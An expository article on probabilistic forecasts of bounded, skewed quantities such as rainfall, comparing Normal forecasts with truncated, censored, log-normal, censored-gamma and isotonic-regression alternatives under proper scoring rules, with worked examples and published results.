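# Normal and distribution-free forecasts of bounded and skewed quantities

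## How a Normal forecast comes to include impossible values

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every value that a quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single number. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts for rain and wind, grid operators use them to balance supply against demand, and central banks publish them for inflation and growth. Many of these forecasts use the Normal distribution, also called the Gaussian, which is a symmetric bell curve defined by its mean and standard deviation. It is easy to fit and compute with, and it works well for many quantities.

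The Normal curve falls quickly on both sides of the mean but never reaches zero, so a Normal forecast of tomorrow's rain gives some probability to a negative amount. That probability is often too small to matter, but when a quantity lies close to its bound, it can reach a tenth or even a third, leaving too little for the values that can occur. A Normal forecast also misplaces probability when outcomes extend much further in one direction than in the other, because the curve is symmetric.

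### Predictive distributions, quantiles and intervals

The *predictive distribution* is the full set of probabilities that a forecast gives. It is meant to match the *conditional distribution*, which is the outcome's actual distribution given what is known at the time of the forecast. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of time-series methods, describes estimating the conditional distribution as the aim of probabilistic forecasting, with single-number forecasts and intervals as summaries of it.

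The cumulative distribution function of a predictive distribution, $F(x)$, gives the probability that the outcome is at most $x$. Its inverse gives the *quantiles*. The outcome falls below the 0.9 quantile with probability 0.9, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, usually written $1-\alpha$. The usual choice is the central interval, which leaves probability $\alpha/2$ on each side, so a 95% interval ($\alpha = 0.05$) runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile. A *Normal forecast* is a predictive distribution assumed to be Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its central 95% interval runs from $\mu - 1.96\sigma$ to $\mu + 1.96\sigma$.

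*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at every level, and coverage is one test of it. A forecast can pass this test for 95% intervals and fail it for 80% intervals. It can also pass for 95% intervals even though all of its misses fall on the same side.

*Skewness* measures lopsidedness. It is usually defined as the average of $((Y-\mu)/\sigma)^3$, which is zero for any symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the high side. Rain, sales and waiting times tend to have positive skewness because they cannot go below zero and are occasionally very high. The Normal distribution has zero skewness whatever its mean and standard deviation, so estimating those two numbers more carefully cannot make it lopsided.

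### Where the shape comes from

A *parametric forecast* assumes a named family of distributions and estimates its parameters from data. The simplest method adds a symmetric band around a single-number forecast. Besher and colleagues describe a version called pre-control limits, in which the forecaster computes the standard deviation of past errors and reports the forecast plus or minus a fixed multiple of it. A multiple of 1.5 gives an expected coverage of about 86% if the errors are Normal with constant variance. More elaborate systems use a neural network to output both the mean and the standard deviation. DeepAR, which the survey discusses, passes the scale parameter through a function whose output is always positive, because a standard deviation cannot be negative. This constrains only the width of the distribution, so if the chosen family is Normal, the forecast still assigns some probability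 to outcomes below zero.

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, take a published single-number forecast $X$ as given and model only its error $e = Y - X$, where $Y$ is the outcome. The probability that the outcome is at most $y$ is then the probability that the error is at most $y - X$. If the outcome cannot be negative, the error cannot be less than $-X$, so the smallest possible error changes with every forecast. A Normal error distribution centred on zero has no such limit, so it gives some probability to negative outcomes. This is a problem for rainfall, but not in practice for economic growth, Krüger and Plett's subject, which can be negative.

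A *distribution-free forecast* assumes no named family of distributions. It may consist of separately estimated quantiles, of past errors drawn at random and added to a new forecast, or of samples from a generative model, such as a diffusion model, which generates them by removing noise step by step. In a stricter sense, the term means a forecast with guaranteed coverage whatever the distribution of the data. Conformal intervals, whose width is based on errors on held-out data, have this guarantee under certain conditions.

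Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, surveyed large forecasting models pretrained on many time series and found that two thirds of them produce only single-number or parametric forecasts. They note that a parametric forecast uses its data as efficiently as possible in large samples when the assumed distribution family is right. When a model assumes a Gaussian distribution but the data are skewed or heavy-tailed, the parameter estimates become biased and the intervals lose their calibration. Quantile forecasts avoid assuming a family, but they are unreliable beyond the levels on which the model trained, so a model with quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 gives little information about the 0.99 quantile.

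A forecast that drops the Normal assumption can still include impossible values. For example, a method that resamples past errors may add an error of −1.2 millimetres to a forecast of 0.5 millimetres of rain, which gives −0.7 millimetres. Besher and colleagues note that a flexible output distribution does not automatically stay within the range of possible values, and they list this among the limits that otherwise different methods share.

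### The share of a Normal forecast below zero

For a Normal forecast the size of the problem follows from one ratio. Write $Y = \mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard Normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then $Y$ is negative exactly when $Z$ is less than $-\mu/\sigma$, so

$$P(Y<0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Normal. Units cancel, and it makes no difference whether the forecast is in millimetres or inches. For an upper bound $u$, such as the capacity of a power plant, the same argument gives the share above it as $\Phi((\mu-u)/\sigma)$.

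The 95% interval reaches below zero when $\mu - 1.96\sigma < 0$, which means the standard deviation exceeds about 51% of the mean. An 80% interval is narrower, so it reaches below zero only when the standard deviation exceeds about 78% of the mean.

| Standard deviation ÷ mean | Probability below zero | Lower end of the 95% interval, as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.51 |
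| 0.33 | 0.13% | 0.35 |
| 0.51 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | −0.47 |
| 1.00 | 15.9% | −0.96 |
| 1.50 | 25.2% | −1.94 |
| 2.00 | 30.9% | −2.92 |

The probability of impossible values rises steeply at first as the errors grow relative to the mean, then levels off towards one half. A forecaster can ignore the bound when the errors are a quarter of the mean. When they are as large as the mean, a Normal forecast assigns nearly a sixth of its probability to impossible values.

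Each forecast has its own ratio of mean to standard deviation, and a yearly average can hide the days when that ratio is low. If a method uses a standard deviation of 3 for every day, it puts 0.04% of its probability below zero on a day with a forecast mean of 10, but 37% on a day with a mean of 1. Much of this problem comes from assuming constant variance, and letting the standard deviation shrink with the mean would fix a good part of it. Where the standard deviation really is as large as the mean, the problem comes from the shape of the Normal distribution.

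### An example with the right mean and the right spread

The exponential distribution is a standard model for quantities whose values are most common near zero and steadily rarer above it. With a mean of 2, its cumulative distribution function is $1 - e^{-y/2}$ for $y \ge 0$. Its standard deviation and skewness are both 2, and its median is 1.39, since 63% of outcomes fall below the mean.

Suppose the true conditional distribution is exponential with mean 2, and the forecast is Normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Both parameters are correct, and a Normal model would estimate them from unlimited data, so every fault of the forecast comes from its shape. Because the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1, the forecast puts $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%, of its probability below zero. Its 95% interval runs from −1.92 to 5.92, whereas the true quantiles at 0.025 and 0.975 are 0.05 and 7.38.

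No outcome can fall below this interval, and outcomes exceed it with probability $e^{-2.96}$, or 5.2%, so the coverage is 94.8%. Anyone who checked only the coverage would judge the forecast nearly perfect. But a shopkeeper who stocked up to 5.92 units, expecting to run out 2.5% of the time, would run out about twice as often.

The agreement at 95% is also a coincidence of the level chosen. The 50% interval covers 53.5% of outcomes and the 80% interval covers 89.8%, both too many, while the 99% interval covers only 97.2%. The forecast is too wide in the middle of the distribution and too narrow far out in the upper tail, and these errors happen to cancel at a level just below 95%.

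The fault shows up in the probability integral transform, which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If a forecast is calibrated, the transforms of many outcomes should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, the smallest possible outcome, zero, has a transform of 0.159. The first tenth of a histogram of the transforms is therefore empty, and the rest of the histogram holds more than its even share.

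### Scores for a whole distribution

Diagnostics of that kind show whether a forecast is faulty. To decide which of two faulty forecasts is better, forecasters use a *scoring rule*, a function that assigns a number to a predictive distribution and an outcome. The rule should be *proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A rule is proper if, when the outcome comes from a distribution $G$, forecasting $G$ gives an expected score at least as good as any other forecast would. It is strictly proper if only $G$ attains that best score. Under a proper rule, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, but the formulas below use the opposite sign, so lower is better.

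The word "score" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that in statistics and machine learning it typically refers to the gradient of the log density. This gradient is what a diffusion model learns, and it is not a measure of forecast quality.

**Log score.** If the forecast has a density $f$, the log score is

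$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y) = -\log f(y).$$

The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. For a Normal forecast it is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + (y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the mean. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) accordingly describes it as more sensitive to outliers than the CRPS. The score is infinite if the outcome falls where the forecast has zero density. This never happens with a Normal forecast, because its density is positive everywhere, but a forecast with a hard bound in the wrong place receives an infinite score the first time an outcome crosses that bound.

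**CRPS.** The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole cumulative distribution function with the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 0 to the left of the outcome and 1 from the outcome onwards, so it is the function that a perfect forecast, certain of $y$, would have. The integral adds up the squared gap between that step and the forecast. An equivalent form, valid when the forecast has a finite mean, is

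$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = E\lvert X-y\rvert - \tfrac12 E\lvert X-X'\rvert ,$$

with $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average distance of the draws from the outcome, and the second gives credit for honest spread. A single-number forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is simply its absolute error. The score keeps the unit of the outcome.

For many families the integral has an exact solution. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, a description of a software package for the language R, collect these solutions. For the Normal distribution, with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $\varphi$ the standard Normal density, it is

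$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

When the outcome is far from the forecast, the CRPS grows linearly with the distance between them, while the log score of a Normal forecast grows with the square of that distance. The CRPS stays finite even when the forecast gave the outcome zero probability, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) stresses, so it penalizes an occasional bad forecast less severely. Unlike the log score, it doesn't require a density, as *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) notes. This is useful for forecasts that put positive probability on a single value, such as exactly zero, and for forecasts that exist only as a set of samples.

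**Pinball loss.** For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = (\tau - \mathbf{1}\{y<q\})(y-q).$$

The pinball loss is $\tau$ per unit of distance when the outcome is above $q$ and $1-\tau$ per unit when it is below. At level 0.975, a forecast one unit too low therefore has 39 times the loss of one that is one unit too high. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss by $\tau$ per unit when the outcome is above it and increases the loss by $1-\tau$ per unit when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome is below $q$ with probability $\tau$, so the true quantile minimises the average loss. Integrating the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

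**Interval score.** For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

The interval score, which Besher and colleagues call the Winkler score, is the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. It always penalizes width, and it penalizes a miss in proportion to the outcome's distance from the interval. At 95% the factor $2/\alpha$ is 40, so missing by a tenth of a unit adds as much to the score as four extra units of width. The score is the same wherever the outcome lands inside the interval. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), on scenario analysis for financial portfolios, states that the CRPS combines performance at every quantile level, while the interval score samples only two. An average of interval scores, suitably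 weighted, approaches the CRPS as more levels are included, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) documents a weighted interval score that does this.

An outcome of 12 in the exponential example shows how the scores differ. The chance of an outcome of 12 or more is one in 400. The Normal forecast has a log score of 14.1, against 6.7 for the true distribution, a heavy penalty for a tail that is too thin. The interval scores are 251 and 192 respectively. The CRPS, however, is slightly lower for the Normal forecast, at 8.87 against 9.01. The Normal forecast has the lower CRPS for every outcome above about 2, which is 37% of them, but the true distribution has the lower average because it does better by a larger total margin on the smaller outcomes. A proper score guarantees only that the true distribution does best on average, so single cases are weak evidence of which forecast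 is better.

The true distribution has an average CRPS of exactly 1.00, and the Normal forecast has an average of 1.05. The excess, 0.053, is the integral of $(F-G)^2$, the squared gap between the forecast's distribution function and the true one. Only 0.014 of it comes from values below zero, because the gap there is at most 0.159 and squaring makes it smaller still. Putting about a sixth of the probability on impossible values therefore adds less than 1.5% to the CRPS.

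The same fault is far more visible in the interval score. The expected score is 12.0 for the Normal forecast and 9.35 for the true quantiles. The Normal forecast's score consists of 7.84 for the interval's width and a penalty of 4.15 for outcomes above the interval. The part of the interval from −1.92 to zero adds 1.92 to every score, although it can never contain an outcome.

### Clipping, truncation, censoring and logarithms

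The simplest repair is *clipping*, which moves impossible forecast values to the nearest bound after the model has produced them. The interval in the example becomes 0 to 5.92. Coverage stays at 94.8% because no outcomes lay in the part removed, and the expected interval score falls by 1.92, the width of that part, to 10.1. Clipping the whole distribution lowers the CRPS from 1.05 to 1.04 by removing the contribution from below zero. However, it also puts 15.9% of the probability at exactly zero, a value that an exponential outcome never takes, raises the forecast mean from 2 to 2.17, and leaves the upper tail as thin as before.

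*Truncation* cuts the distribution at the bound and rescales the rest to total one. Above zero, the density of a truncated Normal forecast is the Normal density divided by $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the share that survives the cut. Dividing by 0.841 lifts the whole curve by 19%, and the mean moves to

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)},$$

which is about 2.58 in the example. The median becomes 2.40, although the true median is 1.39. The 95% interval is now 0.17 to 6.07 and covers only 87% of outcomes, since 8% fall below its lower end and 5% above its upper one. Its expected interval score is 10.0, a little better than clipping. The expected CRPS is 1.12, *worse* than that of the untouched Normal forecast. Cutting off the impossible part has pushed the remainder too high, and the CRPS registers that shift along the whole length of the distribution.

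This is the result of truncating a finished forecast. A Normal distribution that is truncated in the model from the start can do much better, because fitting can then produce different parameters. With a location of −200 and a scale of 20, for example, the part above zero is the far tail of a bell curve and is nearly identical to an exponential distribution with mean 1.96. The parameters no longer describe the mean and spread of anything observable, but the shape is right. *STRAND* (2026), a model of gene activity in single cells, likewise builds truncation into its likelihood. It gives separate probability to an activity of exactly zero and uses a truncated Normal for the errors of positive values, with the rescaling term $\log(1-\Phi(\cdot))$ in the formula, so no prediction needs clipping afterwards.

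*Censoring* moves all the probability beyond a bound onto the bound itself. *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) gives the version with two bounds: a point mass at the lower limit, a point mass at the upper limit and the ordinary Normal density in between. The resulting distribution has the same form as a clipped one, but the model is fitted differently. A censored model treats an observed zero as the event that an underlying Normal variable was at or below zero, so the observation contributes $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ to the likelihood. This changes the estimates a great deal when many observations are exactly on the bound, which is the case censoring suits. In the exponential example, observations cluster near zero but none equal it. Every observation therefore enters the likelihood through the plain Normal density, the estimates remain 2 and 2,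 and censoring gives the same forecast and scores as clipping.

The last repair models the logarithm of the outcome as Normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The outcome itself then has a *log-normal* distribution, which is always positive and skewed upwards. Its mean is $e^{m+s^2/2}$, and its variance is the squared mean times $e^{s^2}-1$. To match a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, $s^2$ must be $\log 2$ and $m$ half of that. The 95% interval then runs from 0.28 to 7.23. The upper end is close to the true 7.38, and the median, 1.41, is close to the true 1.39. The lower end is much too high, because the log-normal density falls to zero near zero, where the exponential density is highest. As a result, 13% of outcomes fall below the interval, and coverage is about 84%. The expected interval score is still 9.8, the best of the repairs so far, because those outcomes miss the interval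 by less than 0.28. The expected CRPS is 1.01.

A forecaster who takes logarithms would more likely fit the Normal curve to the logged data than match the mean and variance. For an exponential outcome, this gives quite a different log-normal forecast, with $m$ about 0.12, $s$ about 1.28 and a 95% interval from 0.09 to 13.87. Coverage rises to 95.5%, but the interval is so wide that its expected score is 13.9, worse than that of the original Normal forecast with its negative lower end. This method also fails when the outcome can be exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm.

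### Different scores, different winners

The table compares these forecasts. Each score is an expected value over exponential outcomes with mean 2, and each interval is a 95% interval.

| Forecast | Interval | Coverage | Interval score | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True exponential | 0.05 to 7.38 | 95.0% | 9.35 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Normal | −1.92 to 5.92 | 94.8% | 12.0 | 1.05 | 2.11 |
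| Normal, clipped or censored | 0 to 5.92 | 94.8% | 10.1 | 1.04 | 2.11 |
| Normal, truncated afterwards | 0.17 to 6.07 | 87.2% | 10.0 | 1.12 | 1.94 |
| Log-normal, same mean and variance | 0.28 to 7.23 | 84.4% | 9.8 | 1.01 | 2.08 |
| Log-normal, fitted to logarithms | 0.09 to 13.87 | 95.5% | 13.9 | 1.02 | 1.78 |

Among the five imperfect forecasts, the one with the worst coverage has the best interval score and the best CRPS. Truncation gives the worst CRPS in the table and the second-best interval score among the five. The log-normal forecast fitted to logarithms has a better CRPS and log score than the Normal forecast but a worse interval score, so two people using different proper scores could disagree about which of the two is better.

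In the log-score column, truncation improves the Normal forecast by 0.17, which is $-\log 0.841$, because removing probability from impossible values raises the density at every possible one. Clipping does not improve the score, because it moves that probability to a single point that no outcome hits. The log-normal forecast with the same mean and variance scores only slightly better than the Normal, because it gives little density to very small outcomes. For an outcome of 0.05, its log score is 5.8, which is worse than the Normal forecast's 2.1.

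More data would not settle these disagreements, because the figures are already averages over infinitely many outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that every proper score ranks the true distribution first in the long run, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. They consider this unavoidable and conclude that the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. For a reservoir manager worried only about the upper tail, whether the interval's upper end is 5.92 or 7.23 matters much more than the 13% of outcomes that fall below 0.28.

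## Rainfall at weather stations, where many days are exactly zero

Daily rainfall resembles the exponential example in that small amounts are common and large ones rare, but many outcomes are exactly zero. In ten Hungarian cities in the winter of 2010–11, rain fell in 394 of 1,180 forecast cases. A density alone cannot describe this, because it gives zero probability to any single value. A rainfall forecast needs a *point mass* at zero (a positive probability of exactly that amount) and a density for the amounts above it.

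The density needs a long upper tail. *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (Baran and Nemoda, 2015), the source of the Hungarian figures, also covers stations in the western United States. About 45% of the non-zero amounts there were below 5 mm, and 10% were above 30 mm. An exponential distribution with 45% of its values below 5 mm would have 10% above 19 mm.

### Why weather ensembles need correcting

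Weather services estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. Each run predicts a rainfall amount, often zero, so the ensemble doesn't need an assumed family of distributions. It also predicts no negative rainfall, except with some machine-learned models. Ensemble forecasts are often biased and have too little spread.

Baran and Nemoda checked how often the observed amount fell between the ensemble's lowest and highest forecasts. If the observation behaved like one more member of an eight-member ensemble, it would be equally likely to take any of nine ranks. Seven of those ranks lie inside the range, so it should contain 77.8% of outcomes. For the University of Washington's ensemble, the range contained only 68%, and the members had often forecast too much rain. For the 11-member ensemble of the Hungarian Meteorological Service,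 it contained 84%, almost exactly the expected 83.3%, so there was much less for a correction to improve.

### The censored, shifted gamma forecast

One common correction, *ensemble model output statistics*, replaces the ensemble with a single distribution whose parameters depend on the ensemble members. In the original version the distribution is Normal, with mean $a + b\bar X$ and variance $c + dS^2$, where $\bar X$ and $S^2$ are the mean and variance of the ensemble. Baran and Lerch (2017), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, describe this version as a model for temperature and explain that rain requires a distribution with positive probability at zero. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) also fits the Normal formula but adds a censored distribution for rain.

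Baran and Nemoda start from the gamma distribution, which covers positive values only. It has a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, with mean $k\theta$ and variance $k\theta^2$. At $k=1$ it is the exponential distribution, and it becomes more symmetric as $k$ grows. They shift the whole distribution to the left by an amount $\delta$, so that part of it lies below zero, and then censor it, which places that part exactly on zero. With $G_{k,\theta}$ as the gamma's cumulative distribution function, the forecast is

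$$F(x) = G_{k,\theta}(\delta + x) \quad \text{for } x \ge 0,$$

and zero for every negative $x$.

The chance of no rain is $G_{k,\theta}(\delta)$, so the same three parameters determine both the point mass and the tail.

A censored gamma forecast with shape 1, scale 4 mm and shift 1 mm gives a $1-e^{-1/4}$, or 22%, chance of no rain and an $e^{-11/4}$, or 6.4%, chance of more than 10 mm. Its median is 1.8 mm and its mean is 3.1 mm. A Normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation (3.9 mm) puts 21% of its probability below zero, so clipping it at zero would give almost the right chance of a dry day. The Normal forecast is much further off in the upper tail, where it gives a 3.9% chance of more than 10 mm and about a one in 130,000 chance of more than 20 mm, compared with one in 190 for the censored gamma.

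The ensemble enters through the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the gamma distribution before the shift. For members $f_1,\dots,f_m$ with average $\bar f$,

$$\mu = a_0 + a_1f_1 + \dots + a_mf_m, \qquad \sigma^2 = b_0 + b_1\bar f,$$

and then $k=\mu^2/\sigma^2$ and $\theta=\sigma^2/\mu$. The variance grows with the amount of rain expected, because heavy rain is harder to predict than drizzle. Baran and Nemoda also tried making the variance depend on the spread of the members, and this gave significantly worse forecasts for both ensembles.

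To illustrate how the forecast responds to the ensemble mean with made-up coefficients, let $\mu = 1+\bar f$, $\sigma^2 = 4+4\bar f$ and $\delta=1$. The scale is then always 4, and an ensemble mean of 3 mm gives the example above.

| Ensemble mean | Shape | Chance of no rain | Chance of more than 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.25 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 3 mm | 1 | 22% | 6.4% |
| 11 mm | 3 | 0.2% | 48% |

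Baran and Nemoda fit the coefficients and the shift by minimising the average CRPS over the previous 70 days for the American data and 55 for the Hungarian, pooling all stations. The CRPS of this distribution has an exact formula, which keeps the search fast. In the example, it reduces to $y - 6.23\,(1-e^{-y/4}) + 1.21$ for an outcome of $y$ mm. A dry day scores 1.21 and a day with 10 mm scores 5.49. The best possible score is 0.76, when the outcome equals the median. When they fitted by the log score instead, almost every measure of forecast quality got worse.

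### Tests on American and Hungarian rain

Baran and Nemoda compared the censored gamma with the raw ensemble and two established corrections. One correction uses a censored *generalized extreme value* distribution, from a family used to model maxima, with the share of members forecasting no rain as an extra predictor. The other, gamma model averaging, gives each member its own point mass at zero and gamma density, then mixes them with weights based on the members' past performance. The American test covered 20,522 forecast cases from 2008, and the Hungarian test covered the 1,180 winter cases.

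| Forecast | US: CRPS (mm) | US: coverage of 77.8% interval | US: mean width (mm) | Hungary: CRPS (mm) | Hungary: coverage of 83.3% interval | Hungary: mean width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored gamma | 2.252 | 80.5% | 8.35 | 0.465 | 89.2% | 2.19 |
| Extreme value | 2.283 | 79.9% | 8.68 | 0.477 | 86.5% | 2.19 |
| Gamma model averaging | 2.357 | 83.4% | 9.52 | 0.532 | 93.7% | 2.85 |
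| Raw ensemble | 2.929 | 68.0% | 8.60 | 0.485 | 84.2% | 2.44 |

The censored gamma forecast's CRPS was 23% lower than the raw ensemble's in the United States and 4% lower in Hungary. It beat the extreme-value forecast by only 1.4% and 2.5%, but both differences were statistically significant. In Hungary, gamma model averaging did significantly worse than the raw ensemble, so a correction can still make a forecast worse even when it uses the right bound and a sensible distribution family.

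When a forecast gives more than 8.3% probability to a dry day, the lower end of its central 83.3% interval is zero, so the interval leaves out only the top 8.3% of the distribution. A perfect forecast would therefore cover at least 91.7% of outcomes on such days. Since two thirds of the Hungarian cases were dry, a good forecast should have coverage well above 83.3%, and the extreme-value forecast is not better for having coverage closer to that level.

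The censored gamma was weakest at forecasting whether it would rain at all. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On this score, the censored gamma improved on the raw Hungarian ensemble by 9% for any rain, compared with 17% for the extreme-value forecast and 15% for gamma model averaging. This is probably because the censored gamma has no separate parameter for dry days, while model averaging estimates their probability separately and the extreme-value forecast uses the share of dry ensemble members. For amounts above 30 mm in the United States, the improvements were 24% for both the censored gamma and the extreme-value forecast and 19% for model averaging.

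### Isotonic distributional regression

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, avoid choosing a family of distributions. Their method assumes only that a higher predictor, here the rainfall forecast, means a *stochastically higher* outcome. If $x \le x'$, then for every amount $y$ the probability of at most $y$ of rain is at least as high after a forecast of $x$ as after a forecast of $x'$. A day with a forecast of 8 mm may turn out drier than a day with a forecast of 2 mm, but under this assumption it cannot have a higher probability of being dry.

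Suppose a forecaster has records of five days, sorted by the amount forecast. The forecasts were 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm, and the outcomes were 0, 3, 0, 2 and 9 mm.

1. Choose a threshold, such as 2 mm, and write 1 for each day at or below it and 0 for each day above it. The five days give 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.
2. These numbers should never rise as the forecast rises. Wherever they do, pool the neighbouring days and replace their values with the average, until no rise remains. The second, third and fourth days become 2/3 each, which gives 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0.
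3. Repeat this for every amount that occurred. The results for one forecast amount, taken together, form its cumulative distribution function.

| Forecast | Outcome | Chance of no rain | Chance of at most 2 mm | Chance of at most 3 mm | Chance of at most 9 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 mm | 3 mm | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 mm | 0 mm | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 mm | 2 mm | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
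| 8 mm | 9 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For $n$ days sorted by forecast, the same calculation in one formula is

$$\hat F_i(z) = \min_{k\le i}\;\max_{j\ge i}\;\frac{1}{j-k+1}\sum_{l=k}^{j}\mathbf 1\{y_l\le z\}.$$

A new forecast of 3 mm lies halfway between 2 and 4, so its probabilities are the averages of those two rows: 1/4 for no rain, 5/12 for exactly 2 mm and 1/3 for exactly 3 mm. Five days are far too few, but with thousands of days the steps become small. The point mass at zero needs no special treatment, since zero is just an outcome that occurred often.

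Henzi and colleagues proved that this fit has the lowest average CRPS on the training data of all forecasts that obey the ordering. It also has the lowest pinball loss at every level and the lowest interval score. All these scores therefore rank the same fit first on the training data, but they can still rank forecasts differently on new data, as they did with the imperfect forecasts of an exponential outcome.

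With several predictors, the forecaster must decide when one day counts as higher than another. A common rule requires every predictor to be at least as high. If some predictors are higher and others lower, the two days put no constraint on each other. If too few days are comparable, the method pools little data and each day's distribution shrinks towards that day's outcome. The ordering also rules out two days with the same typical amount but different spread, because their distribution functions would cross. Henzi and colleagues consider this a minor restriction for rain, which is skewed and bounded below, and a larger one for symmetric quantities.

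### Four airports, one to five days ahead

The case study by Henzi and colleagues used 24-hour rainfall totals at Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports. The predictors came from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Fifty of the members differ only by random changes to their starting conditions, so the main version of the method used the mean of those 50, along with the high-resolution run and the unperturbed control run. The test covered 2015 and 2016, about 700 days for each airport and lead time.

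The parametric alternatives were gamma model averaging, the censored extreme-value forecast and a censored logistic regression. The regression models the square root of rainfall with a logistic distribution censored at zero. The logistic distribution is symmetric, with heavier tails than the Normal. This regression had the best CRPS overall, but the isotonic forecasts scored close to it and beat model averaging in many of the comparisons, without requiring a choice of distribution family. The isotonic forecasts needed more data, training on 2,500 to 3,000 days at three of the airports and 1,500 at Heathrow, whereas the extreme-value forecast and model averaging used only the latest 720.

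Scores worsened with lead time. Slides about the method, hosted by ECMWF, list the raw ensemble's CRPS at the four airports. The first set of four values is 0.87, 1.41, 0.87 and 1.03 mm, and the third is 0.98, 1.50, 1.01 and 1.17 mm. If each set is for one more day of lead time, as the steady rise suggests, the average score worsened by about 11% between the first day and the third.

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, reanalysed the study to find where the differences come from. They split the average CRPS into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the weather. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating a forecast would lower its score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than one that states the same long-run distribution every day. The average CRPS rose with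 lead time because the forecasts discriminated less well. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Among the corrections, the extreme-value and logistic forecasts, whose shape is fixed, discriminated better, while the isotonic forecasts and model averaging were better calibrated. The recalibration in this analysis is itself an isotonic regression fitted to the test data, so these measures are not wholly independent of the isotonic forecasts.

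The isotonic forecasts had better Brier scores than the extreme-value forecast for whether it would rain. They also beat the logistic regression one and two days ahead, but the logistic regression was better at five days. They did less well at forecasting the amount of rain. Henzi and colleagues suggest that this is because the method cannot forecast more rain than the largest amount in its training data and does not use the spread of the ensemble.

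### Spikes in the calibration of isotonic forecasts

In the five-day example, every fitted probability is a simple fraction because it is an average of ones and zeros over a small pool of days. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that simple fractions also stand out in much larger data sets. They applied the method to three-day wind forecasts from a machine-learned weather model and to simulated data with 5,000 cases in each run. A histogram of the probability integral transforms looked fairly flat with 17 bars, but with 100 bars it had sharp spikes at 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4, and further clusters near 0 and 1.

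The spikes occur because a pool of $b$ days can produce only the fractions $0, 1/b, 2/b$ and so on up to 1. A pool can produce 1/2 only if its size is even, 1/3 only if its size is a multiple of three, and 1/7 only if its size is a multiple of seven. If pool sizes vary widely, a fraction with denominator $q$ appears with frequency roughly proportional to $1/q$. The clusters at 0 and 1 include outcomes outside the range of the training data.

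Earlier studies that called isotonic forecasts well calibrated had mostly used histograms with 10 to 20 bars, which hide the pattern. The practical harm seems small. Biegert and colleagues removed the spikes by replacing each possible outcome with a narrow Normal curve, but this changed the CRPS of the wind forecasts only from 0.4397 to 0.4395 and introduced new departures from a flat histogram.

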